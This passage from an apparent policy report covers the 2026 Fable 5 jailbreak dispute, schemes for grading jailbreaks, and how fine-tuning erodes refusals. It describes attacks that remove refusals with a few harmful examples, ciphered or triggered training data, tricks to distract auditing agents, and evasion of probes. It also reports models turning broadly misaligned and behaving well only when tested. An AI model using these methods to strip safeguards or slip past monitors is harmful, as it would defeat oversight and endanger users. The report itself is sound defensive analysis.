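Within days of the release, researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Tech Policy Press reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to the government.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order an "is-informed" letter, which imposes export controls on one named company. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models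 for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular AI model.

The administration argued that the bypass was serious and that Anthropic had been slow to respond. Officials quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call had included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

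Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that there was no interagency review and that Kessler said none was required.

Anthropic argued that the bypass had revealed nothing dangerous. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The security specialist Kate Moussouris, whom Willison (2026) cites, also regarded the supposed jailbreak as ordinary code repair.

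The public evidence favors Anthropic's position on what the Amazon researchers obtained. If Haiku 4.5 could write the same code, an attacker gained little by getting it from Fable 5. But weaker models' success on those flaws does not show whether the technique would have worked on harder targets, where Mythos 5's abilities are unusual. The officials alleged that the technique gave access to those abilities and Anthropic denied it, but neither published a test that would let outsiders decide.

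### What the fix cost

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned on 1 July, though access to Mythos 5 was still restricted. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

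The 99% figure applies to one reported technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block others. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. If Anthropic was right that the bypass exposed no special ability, honest programmers lost some access to the model for very little extra safety. The company could still reasonably have wanted to keep its safety margin, because a technique that gets slightly past the boundary today may get further with more work.

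An independent test in late July gave a better idea of Fable 5's general resistance. The research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were cheaper to jailbreak, and the estimates differed more than a hundredfold across the four models. A determined criminal group could afford $14,000, but the cost would deter casual attackers and give monitoring systems more time to detect attempts.

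Anthropic later loosened some of the restrictions. On 7 August, its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Many of the affected requests were everyday ones, such as interpreting lab results. In the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic also allowed some searching for software vulnerabilities, the kind of work at the centre of the June dispute.

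### Grading a jailbreak

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed four criteria, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including weaker models.
- **Breadth:** how many different attack tasks the same technique works on.
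- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can find or obtain the technique.

Anthropic soon turned these into a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up the scores on the four criteria to get a provisional level. They can raise that level if it seems too low for the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

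Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, before other tools could, would have helped attackers a great deal. The same output would score zero today because scanners and existing models can already find the flaw, as IT Brief New Zealand explains.

If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is correct, that bypass would also score at or near zero. But the scale would not have resolved the June dispute, because the two sides disagreed about the capability gain. Assessors who judge only the outputs in a report will arrive at a low score, while those who try the technique on harder targets may arrive at a higher one. The provider has an interest in a low score, so somebody else should be able to run the tests.

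CNAS would give that job to a standing government process run by CAISI and the National Security Agency. On 26 June, CNAS proposed four criteria. Three resemble Anthropic's: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the resulting content is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. The fourth, depth, distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one exchange from one that lasts through a long automated task. This addition is useful for cyberattacks, which usually take many steps.

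By November the Frontier Model Forum had taken up the idea. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the Forum's proposal as similar to CVSS, the standard scale for rating software vulnerabilities. The proposal grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

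## How fine-tuning weakens the safeguards held in a model's weights

Fine-tuning a hosted model changes its weights, so it can weaken refusals for every later request to the fine-tuned model, whether or not the customer intends it. A jailbreak, by contrast, has to get past the model's refusals each time someone uses it.

### Three kinds of fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the customer uploads example inputs with the answers the model should give. The company behind the chemistry tutoring app might upload student questions paired with a good teacher's replies. Training then makes the model more likely to write those replies. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) recommends this method for setting a tone or format and for correcting failures to follow instructions, but not for adding entirely new knowledge. Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its cloud, suggests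 starting with 50 to 100 good examples and using 500 or more for a finished product.

In preference fine-tuning, the customer supplies two answers to each prompt and marks the better one. Both companies use a method called direct preference optimization, which Microsoft (2026) explains as showing the model that "this response is better than that one". The objective rewards the model for making the preferred answer more likely and the other one less likely. This suits matters of taste, such as how friendly a shop's assistant should sound. A setting called beta, from 0 to 2, controls how closely the model sticks to its previous behaviour, with higher values keeping it closer. However, training measures the change only on the customer's own prompts. If none of them is harmful, nothing in the objective directly preserves the model's refusals of harmful prompts, even when beta is high.

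In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader, which is a program or another model that scores answers. The platform samples several answers to each prompt, scores them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, according to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*. The model must already get some answers right, or there is nothing to reinforce. Training rewards whatever the grader measures, so if the tutoring company's grader checks only whether a calculation is correct, a refusal scores zero even when refusing was sensible.

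Customers can fine-tune fewer hosted models than before. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026, and existing customers will lose the ability to start new jobs on 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Microsoft advertised itself as the only provider of fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from April 2026. The newest OpenAI models it offered for fine-tuning in May, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, were then about a year old. Their age limits the harm somewhat, because a model that has stopped refusing can still help only with tasks it is able to do.

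### What the training objective leaves out

For supervised fine-tuning, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the objective as follows:

minimise over Δθ: Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ is the model's original weights and Δθ is the change training makes to them. Each example *i* contains a system prompt *sᵢ*, a user message *uᵢ* and the answer *aᵢ* that the customer wants. *p* is the probability that the retrained model would write exactly that answer. The negative logarithm gives a larger penalty when this probability is lower. Training adjusts Δθ to make the total penalty as small as possible.

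Because the model writes one token at a time, the penalty for an answer is the sum of the penalties for its tokens. A token to which the model gives a 90% probability adds about 0.1, and one at 1% adds about 4.6. Training therefore pushes hardest on the tokens that the original model was least likely to write.

The sum covers only the customer's examples. Suppose the tutoring company uploads 500 chemistry questions with helpful answers. The data contains no requests for instructions on making a nerve agent, so the penalty is the same whether or not the retrained model would still refuse one. All 500 examples teach the model to start answering straight away, and that habit can carry over to harmful requests because the same weights handle them.

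### Why the first few words matter so much

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusals can disappear quickly because refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They compared two downloadable models, Meta's Llama-2 and Google's Gemma, with versions that had not been through safety training. On harmful answers, the token probabilities of each model's two versions differed much more over the first few tokens than later on.

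The safety-trained models also opened their refusals in nearly the same way every time. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful instructions. Forcing the base Llama-2 model, which had no safety training, to start with a refusal phrase cut its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A model pretrained on human writing already continues "I cannot" with a refusal, so safety training can get most of its effect by making that opening more likely.

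Ordinary safety training does little to teach the model more than this. People who write example answers don't normally write ones that start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that refuses from the start rarely produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice at recovering from one.

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of a harmful opening multiplied by the probability that the model continues from it. Suppose the opening has a 1% chance and the continuation 90%. The model then answers harmfully 0.9% of the time. If fine-tuning raises the chance of the opening to 30% and the continuation stays at 90%, the model answers harmfully 27% of the time. Fine-tuning can have this effect without teaching the model anything about weapons or fraud.

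In 2024 experiments, Qi and colleagues tracked Llama-2-7B-Chat as they trained it on 100 harmful examples. The penalty and the changes were both largest on the first few tokens of each answer. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

They then tested the explanation by changing the training objective to keep the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values. With this constraint, training on the same harmful data produced a rate of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under the standard objective. Training on harmless dialogue summaries produced 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and the model was nearly as good at summarizing. However, its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 41.7% to 37.4%. A provider could use this constraint because it runs the training itself, whereas someone with a downloaded model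 can leave it out. But the researchers tried only three known attacks, and someone who knew about the constraint might find data that works around it.

*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) describes safety training in current models as shallow and proposes having the model assess a request before committing to a reply. In its tests, the effect of the training spread across the whole assessment instead of being concentrated in the first few tokens.

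The opening words are probably only part of the explanation. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several others, including evidence that safety training depends on a small share of the weights, and that models quickly revert towards what they learned from the much larger dataset used in their original training. These accounts are compatible, since a small change to the weights could show up mainly in the opening words.

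### Deliberate and accidental loss

The 2023 study, by researchers at Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM, measured deliberate and accidental loss of safeguards on the same two models. These were GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface, and the downloadable Llama-2-7b-Chat. Before and after fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues tested each model with 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories drawn from OpenAI's and Meta's lists of prohibited uses. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that got a 5.

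| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo (hosted), before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat (downloadable), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because the researchers used a different system prompt with each kind of data.

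In one study, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, removed most of its refusals. The training examples did not overlap with the test questions, so the model had not simply memorised answers to them. Ten examples could hardly have taught the model to write malware, and Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief on the study, concludes that the training took away the guardrails and exposed abilities the model already had.

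Alpaca and Dolly are popular collections of everyday instructions and answers that an honest developer might use. Training on either one did much less damage than training on the harmful examples, but GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave the worst grade of answer more than five times as often afterward. The researchers give the example of a chatbot for high-school students whose developer trusts the original model's safety training and does not check it again. The tutoring company could make the same mistake. Its tests would show that the chemistry explanations had improved, but nobody would think to test how the app responds to requests about fraud.

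Accidental loss of safeguards varies considerably between models and tasks. In the 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT on the same three harmless tasks. Llama's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on dialogue summaries and to 15.4% after training on database queries, but only to 3.3% after training on school mathematics. Gemma's rate began at 1.8% and never went above 2.9%. Developers therefore can't tell from results on another model whether their own is safe.

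*Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) cites further work that found accidental loss of safeguards across several model families and in models adapted for biomedicine, finance and law. Developers in those fields have good reasons to fine-tune, and their users may be more likely than most to act on a bad answer.

Deliberate and accidental losses of safeguards need different responses. A provider can ban someone who removes refusals deliberately, and it has a chance of catching explicitly harmful training data. Banning doesn't solve the problem when a company weakens the safeguards by accident with ordinary customer-service transcripts, and the transcripts may contain nothing harmful to detect. The provider could warn the company instead, and the company would probably welcome that.

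Stanford HAI argues that fine-tuning interfaces bring the risks of hosted models closer to those of open ones, and that bypassing the safeguards inside the model was just as easy and cheap for both. That was true of safeguards in the weights in 2023, but a hosted provider can also keep its classifiers running, screen the training data, and test the retrained model before the customer uses it. These checks don't fully solve the problem. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) indicates in its background section that later studies weakened the safeguards of commercial models even when the providers screened the training data.

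The 2023 figures are now history in any case. OpenAI scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo and its fine-tuned versions to shut down on 23 October 2026.

### How far safety scores vary

Most studies of this kind fine-tune a model once and test it once. Fraser and colleagues, at Canada's National Research Council, examined how much the result changes when the process is repeated. They fine-tuned two small downloadable models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They repeated each training run five times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, which fixes chance choices such as the order of the examples. They saved 150 fine-tuned versions, or checkpoints, tested them on 440 unsafe requests, and used an automatic evaluator to count how many requests each one fulfilled.

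Fine-tuning on the harmless Alpaca and Dolly data raised the harmfulness score in every case, which strengthens the main finding, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, a Llama model after four passes through Dolly fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the 440 requests depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests. If a developer tested a new safeguard and the score fell from 82% to 75%, chance alone could explain the drop.

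Sampling added further variation. At a temperature of 0.7, testing the same checkpoint five times gave five different scores, and the spread was generally wider for fine-tuned models than for the originals. Given the same racist request, one fine-tuned Llama told the user to be ashamed on one attempt and wrote racist abuse on another. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased Llama's average harmfulness but had no clear effect on Mistral's. A developer who checks each refusal only once, at temperature 0, could easily miss failures that users will see.

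The score is also limited because it counts a request as fulfilled even if the answer is harmless. When the researchers asked for insults to use against a relative at dinner, the Llama model's weak remark about the economy and the Mistral model's list of obscenities both counted as failures.

Fraser and colleagues also tested whether the damage comes from the new content or from retraining itself. They had Llama write its own answers to the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, then trained it on those answers. Harmfulness ended up much lower than after training on the human-written answers, and with Dolly it even fell below the original model's at first. The loss formula suggests this is because a model's own answers are already likely under its existing weights, so they produce small penalties and small changes.

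The researchers got a quite different result when they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a hosted model, on the same data through OpenAI's interface. On average, the fine-tuned versions fulfilled fewer harmful requests than the original, though the scores again varied widely. Each Alpaca run cost $17.42, and the Dolly run cost $37.95. According to OpenAI's log, the company tested each model against its usage policies before releasing it to the customer. OpenAI also flagged the researchers' account for political campaigning because ten of the test questions asked for political persuasion, and the researchers dropped those questions from part of the study.

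This result is encouraging, but it's hard to say what it means for the weights. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI added protection either during training or when the model answers, but they could not tell which from outside. If a filter was blocking answers, the model's own tendency to refuse might still have weakened. Some answers that got through were more toxic than anything the original model had written, including a death threat. Given this result, the 2023 measurements of accidental safeguard loss don't carry over directly to later hosted models, but tests of one small model with two datasets are not enough to show that providers have solved the problem.

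### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change how a model responds to harmless requests. Betley and colleagues introduced the term "emergent misalignment" in 2025 to describe bad behaviour that appears across many unrelated tasks after training on a narrow one. They had trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also behaved badly on questions unrelated to programming.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from the loss of refusals. A model that has lost its refusals helps with harmful requests, while a model with emergent misalignment may give harmful or dishonest answers to people who didn't ask for them. Emergent misalignment appears across model families and sizes, even when training adjusts the weights only through a very small add-on.

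*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives one measure of how much fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. After the researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B, a downloadable model, on risky financial data, its share of misaligned answers in a general test rose from zero to 40.7%, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adjusting the model's internal activity to push it towards honesty raised its honesty score above the original level, but more than a fifth of its answers in the general test were still misaligned.

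Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the same narrow training did much more damage on some test questions than on others. They could partly predict which questions from the model's internal activity before training. They also tried different learning schedules, looking for one that taught the narrow task equally well but left the model better behaved elsewhere, and found no strong example.

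Researchers still disagree about why such narrow data has such broad effects. One possibility is that the original model has already learned something like a bad character from the villains and cheats in its training text, and that narrow training brings it out. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports some of the best evidence for this. The researchers identified a small set of directions in the model's internal activity and blocked them throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking an equally large random set of directions left the rate at 27.5%, so the effect did not come from disrupting the model in general. Adding the identified directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced broad misalignment.

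The provider of a hosted model could in principle block the same directions while running a customer's fine-tuning job. It would first have to show that this works on its own models and doesn't spoil the training the customer paid for.

For now, emergent misalignment is a problem for hosted services because the usual safeguards are designed to detect other things. A customer could cause it by accident, for instance by training a coding assistant on an old collection of insecure code. The model might still refuse every harmful request in a safety test, and a classifier built to recognise instructions for weapons isn't designed to stop it from giving a pensioner reckless investment advice.

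## Checks that providers run on fine-tuning jobs

Because fine-tuning runs on the provider's servers, the provider can screen the training data, adjust the training, test the finished model and refuse to deploy it. If it deploys the model, it can still filter requests to the model and the model's answers. OpenAI says it runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models.

### From upload to deployment

Before training starts, Microsoft's cloud automatically screens the examples that a customer such as the tutoring company has uploaded. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* lists four categories of harmful content it checks for: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the screen finds content above a set severity, the job fails. Microsoft then sends the customer a message naming the categories and doesn't charge for the job.

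A moderation filter on training data will stop somebody who uploads openly violent text, but not somebody whose examples each look harmless. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, ran OpenAI's public moderation tool over the training data for eight known attacks, and it flagged nothing in most of them. In one dataset that mixed 1% malicious examples with 99% ordinary ones, the tool flagged only ordinary examples, including a rambling passage about why people fear death. A stricter setting would probably have rejected much more harmless text before it caught the attack.

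The provider can also add its own examples to the training data, pairing harmful requests with refusals. These examples create a penalty for losing the refusals, which a customer's chemistry questions alone would not. If the model's probability of writing one of those refusals drops from 98% to 50%, the penalty for that example rises from 0.02 to 0.69, so training pushes the probability back up.

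Adding refusals to the fine-tuning data works best for requests that resemble the added examples. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) describes models that refuse a harmful question in plain English but answer it in a code they learned during fine-tuning. Extra refusals in plain English might do little to prevent that. They could also make the model less useful to a legitimate customer, such as a poisons helpline that needs frank answers about overdoses.

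OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, suggests that customers whose models fail a safety test add training data for the categories where the models did poorly.

Once training ends, the provider tests the model itself. Microsoft simulates conversations with it and measures how often its answers contain the same four kinds of harmful content. OpenAI tests 13 categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm, and "illicit" advice on how to commit crimes. Microsoft's list has no separate category for fraud or hacking. Both companies set their own pass marks, block any model that fails, and tell the customer which categories it failed.

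Microsoft's customers cannot change these thresholds, which are separate from the content filters they configure for their own apps. A customer's filter settings therefore don't affect whether its model passes. This is sensible because the test measures what the new weights will produce, while a customer can change its filter settings the day after deployment.

Unfinished versions of a model need testing too. OpenAI saves usable copies from the last three passes through the data. Microsoft lets customers pause a job and deploy the version trained so far, but it runs its safety evaluation on that version first. Otherwise, a customer could stop a job early and use a model that nobody had tested.

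A fine-tuning job can fail because the provider's safety test breaks, as in a log posted on OpenAI's developer forum under the title *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*. After about 47 minutes of training, OpenAI's system began to evaluate the new model against the company's usage policies. One evaluation hit an internal error, the system retried it, and the job failed after the third attempt. The customer lost a model that may have been safe. Failing the job was probably still the right default, because the alternative was to release a model without a completed test.

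Microsoft doesn't store the training data as part of these evaluations and records only whether the model is deployable. This protects confidential data, but it leaves investigators with less evidence if somebody later misuses the model.

The standard tests can also miss a model that behaves well when a tester asks harmful questions in the ordinary way, and misbehaves only when the request takes a form that the attacker trained it to recognise. Egler and colleagues made eight malicious models through OpenAI's own fine-tuning interface, and all eight got past its defences. Several of them behave this way. In the researchers' illustration, one model gives harmful answers to 4% of ordinary test requests and 57% of the same requests in the attacker's form.

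### An agent that audits the job

Egler and colleagues therefore built an auditor that can work out what form the attacker is using. The auditor is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, given a set of tools and instructions to investigate one fine-tuning job. It can read individual training examples, get a summary of the whole dataset, query the original and fine-tuned models, and write and run code. It can also run the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues used, either as written or adapted to what it finds in the data. It then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10 and explains why.

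The researchers had considered the more capable Claude Opus 4, but its safeguards made it refuse some of the weapons-related and coded material.

The eight attacks covered most of the kinds known at the time. Two trained the model to stop refusing requests when it received a particular system prompt. Two encoded harmful training data to hide it, and one hid a small amount among ordinary examples. Two used the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment, one of them with a hidden trigger. The last used lists of numbers written by a misaligned model. Training on these lists can pass on that model's bad behaviour even though the numbers look meaningless.

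For comparison, the researchers made five benign models, including one trained on Alpaca (a collection of everyday instructions), one on protein data and one on Kashmiri, a language with little training text available. They audited each of the 13 models 20 times with each set of tools, more than 1,400 audits in total.

| What the auditor could use | Caught with no false positives | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 5% false positives |
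|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, both models and adapted safety test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Ten audits and a lead auditor, with training data and both models | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

With all its tools, the auditor caught 56.2% of malicious jobs at a 1% false positive rate, and it caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. The adapted safety test made a large difference. In one audit, the auditor learned a code from a few training examples, used it to ask the fine-tuned model a harmful question, and decoded the harmful answer. The original model gave a confused reply to the same text.

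The attack with number lists was the hardest to detect because the data gives almost no hint of what is wrong. When the auditor did flag these jobs, it often suspected a different attack. Jobs with a hidden trigger received some of the highest risk scores. The researchers suspect this is because Claude's training data included text about "sleeper agents", models with hidden triggers, so the auditor may do worse on attacks that nobody has written about yet.

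The 56.2% figure depends heavily on a single false alarm, because there were only 100 benign audits for each set of tools and a 1% false positive rate allows just one error. Raising the threshold enough to avoid that error reduces the share of malicious jobs caught to 6.2%. The actual false positive rate could also be much higher than 1%. One error in 100 independent trials is compatible with any rate up to about 5.4%, and these trials were not fully independent because they covered just five models.

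A provider that wants few false alarms might do better with a team of auditing agents than with one. Egler and colleagues had ten agents audit each job separately, then gave their findings to a lead auditor, which could read the full transcripts and investigate further. The team caught 49.4% of malicious jobs without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. A single agent can give too much weight to one odd example, but the lead auditor can check that agent's findings against those of the other nine.

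A single audit with the training data and both models took several minutes and cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the researchers' fine-tuning jobs. However, it caught only 20.3% of malicious jobs at a 1% false positive rate. The fuller set of tools costs more, and ten audits plus a lead would cost more than $10, or over 8% of the price of an average job.

The results also depend on which model is used as the auditor. With the same basic tools, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6%, and Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model, was worse at drawing out harmful behaviour. Sonnet 4 is well over a year old, and a current model would probably catch more. Attackers can also adapt, for example by adding training examples to distract or mislead the auditor. The researchers' attempts at distraction failed, but they expect a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

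### What a flag is worth

Suppose a provider receives 100,000 fine-tuning jobs, 100 of them malicious. An auditor that catches 56.2% of malicious jobs will flag about 56 and miss 44. At a 1% false positive rate, it will also flag 999 of the 99,900 benign jobs, so only about 5% of its 1,055 flags will be correct. If the false positive rate is actually 5%, it will wrongly flag about 5,000 benign jobs, and only about 1% of its flags will be correct.

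Banning every customer whose job is flagged would therefore be a bad policy, because about 95% of the bans would hit honest customers. But the flags still help providers decide which jobs to review. About one in 19 flagged jobs is malicious, compared with one in 1,000 of all jobs. If each review takes an hour, one person could review the 1,055 flagged jobs in roughly six months, while reviewing all 100,000 jobs would take about 50 years.

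The provider could hold a flagged job until someone reads the auditor's report, or ask the customer what the model is for. It could also allow deployment with closer monitoring, which would let most honest customers keep working. The right choice depends on the model. A delay of a day or two seems reasonable for one that could help with a serious cyberattack, but hard to justify for a small model that sorts customer emails.

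A second audit may correct fewer mistakes than hoped, because some honest jobs will look suspicious again for the same reasons. The auditor gave high risk scores to the model trained on protein data, apparently because it classified the data as false medical information. The Kashmiri model occasionally answered harmful requests, though not very helpfully or coherently. Biologists and people working in less common languages could therefore have their jobs put on hold repeatedly.

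Some false alarms were partly correct. Training on the Alpaca dataset can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, and an auditor that detects this has found a real fault, even though the customer is honest. Egler and colleagues count it as a false positive because they set out to detect attacks. A provider could warn that customer and investigate only suspected attacks.

The risk is greater than the count of 44 missed jobs alone would indicate, because attackers can choose the methods that the auditor detects least often and, if they can open new accounts, try again. If each job had an independent 56.2% chance of detection, at least one of three would go undetected 82% of the time. The provider can reduce this risk by linking related accounts and checking the others when one is flagged.

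### Customers' complaints

Honest customers see these checks mainly when a job fails. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a forum post about several GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models, a customer complains that OpenAI rejected a training file as unsafe without identifying the cause. OpenAI's notice said that either too many examples broke its usage policies or the file was an attempt to make the model produce answers that broke them. The customer had checked the file with OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged nothing even at a very sensitive setting, and had used the same file to fine-tune GPT-3.5 without trouble.

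That is weak evidence that the file was harmless, because the same tool flagged nothing in most of the attack datasets that Egler and colleagues tested. But the customer had no better way to check the file, and the notice didn't include enough detail for them to fix it.

OpenAI names the failed category when it rejects a finished model, but this doesn't always help. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, thomas11 describes a $500 job that OpenAI blocked for harassment. The customer said the data was for a specialised computer language and did not contain a single negative word. OpenAI had also wrongly flagged several of the customer's earlier jobs. The customer later learned from OpenAI's support chatbot that there had been no charge because the job had failed.

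The clearest evidence that these checks can be wrong comes from the forum post *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*. A customer repeated an earlier job on GPT-4.1 mini with the same data, settings and random seed. The first model had passed OpenAI's safety tests, but the second failed. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to stop this recurring and that new jobs should work, which suggests that the fault was in the checks.

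These posts can't establish how often the checks go wrong, since people whose jobs pass have little reason to write about it and outsiders can't inspect the data. They do show a problem with how providers explain rejections. Identifying the exact examples that caused a rejection helps honest customers fix their data, but it also helps attackers learn what to change, so naming only the category of problem is a compromise. If a customer has a long record of harmless use, the provider could have a person review the case and share more detail privately.

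### Probes on the deployed model

Some malicious jobs will pass every test before deployment, so the last protection is a filter on the deployed model. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) reported that the company continuously ran automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitored customers' use of them. An external classifier keeps running after fine-tuning, but an attacker who has taught the model a secret code can send requests that the classifier cannot decode.

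The fine-tuned model itself can interpret the code, and its internal activations may reveal this. Youstra and colleagues tested whether a linear probe, the simple kind of formula Anthropic uses in its first-stage filter, could detect harmful intent in these activations. They built a benchmark from fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model. Some versions were trained on benign data about subjects such as proteins and general knowledge. Others were trained to answer harmful requests in one of seven codes.

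The researchers trained one probe on activations from many of these versions at once, including four of the coded ones. They then tested it on requests it had not seen. The probe detected all the harmful requests in the four codes from its training. For codes it had never seen, the results were:

- 96.8% and 99.3% for two new codes that resembled ones in its training
- 99.5% for a code from an unfamiliar family

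OpenAI's moderation tool caught between 0% and 0.2% of the coded requests. A separate Claude model, explicitly told to look for coded messages, caught every request in five of the codes but only 80.7% and 45.8% in the other two. Each fine-tuned model, when asked to judge the requests itself, did better on the difficult codes, catching at least 87.4%, but an attacker could train the model to give false reassurances.

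These results partly address the concern that fine-tuning might shift a model's activations and break a probe. The probe worked on fine-tuned versions it had not seen, as long as its training included several different ones. Training it on plain text alone was not enough, but adding one family of codes greatly improved it. Its accuracy was at least 99.6% on the seven test sets for benign models.

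The evidence covers one base model and one general kind of attack. The researchers did not test attackers who knew about the probe and tried to evade it. They also left for future work a newer attack in which the training answers contain no harmful text, even in encoded form. They dropped two stronger codes from the benchmark because Llama could not produce harmful answers in them, but a more capable model might.

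Their analysis of the activations suggests another way a probe could miss harmful requests. Harmful intent showed up in many independent directions. After they removed the direction the first probe used, they could train another that worked almost as well, and they could repeat this for at least 100 directions. A single probe reads only one direction, so an attacker might find requests whose harmful intent shows up in others. A provider could run several probes with very little extra computation, but somebody would still need to test whether that helps against an attacker who adapts.

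Even the lowest detection rate on an unseen code, 96.8%, would be useful in a live service. An attacker would get about one harmful request in 31 past the probe, and the other 30 would give the provider good reason to suspend the account. This makes probes a good complement to the auditing agent, which checks each job once before release and misses almost half of the malicious ones. The researchers suggest two thresholds for the probe, one for immediate rejection and a lower one for further review.

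### OpenAI closes self-serve fine-tuning

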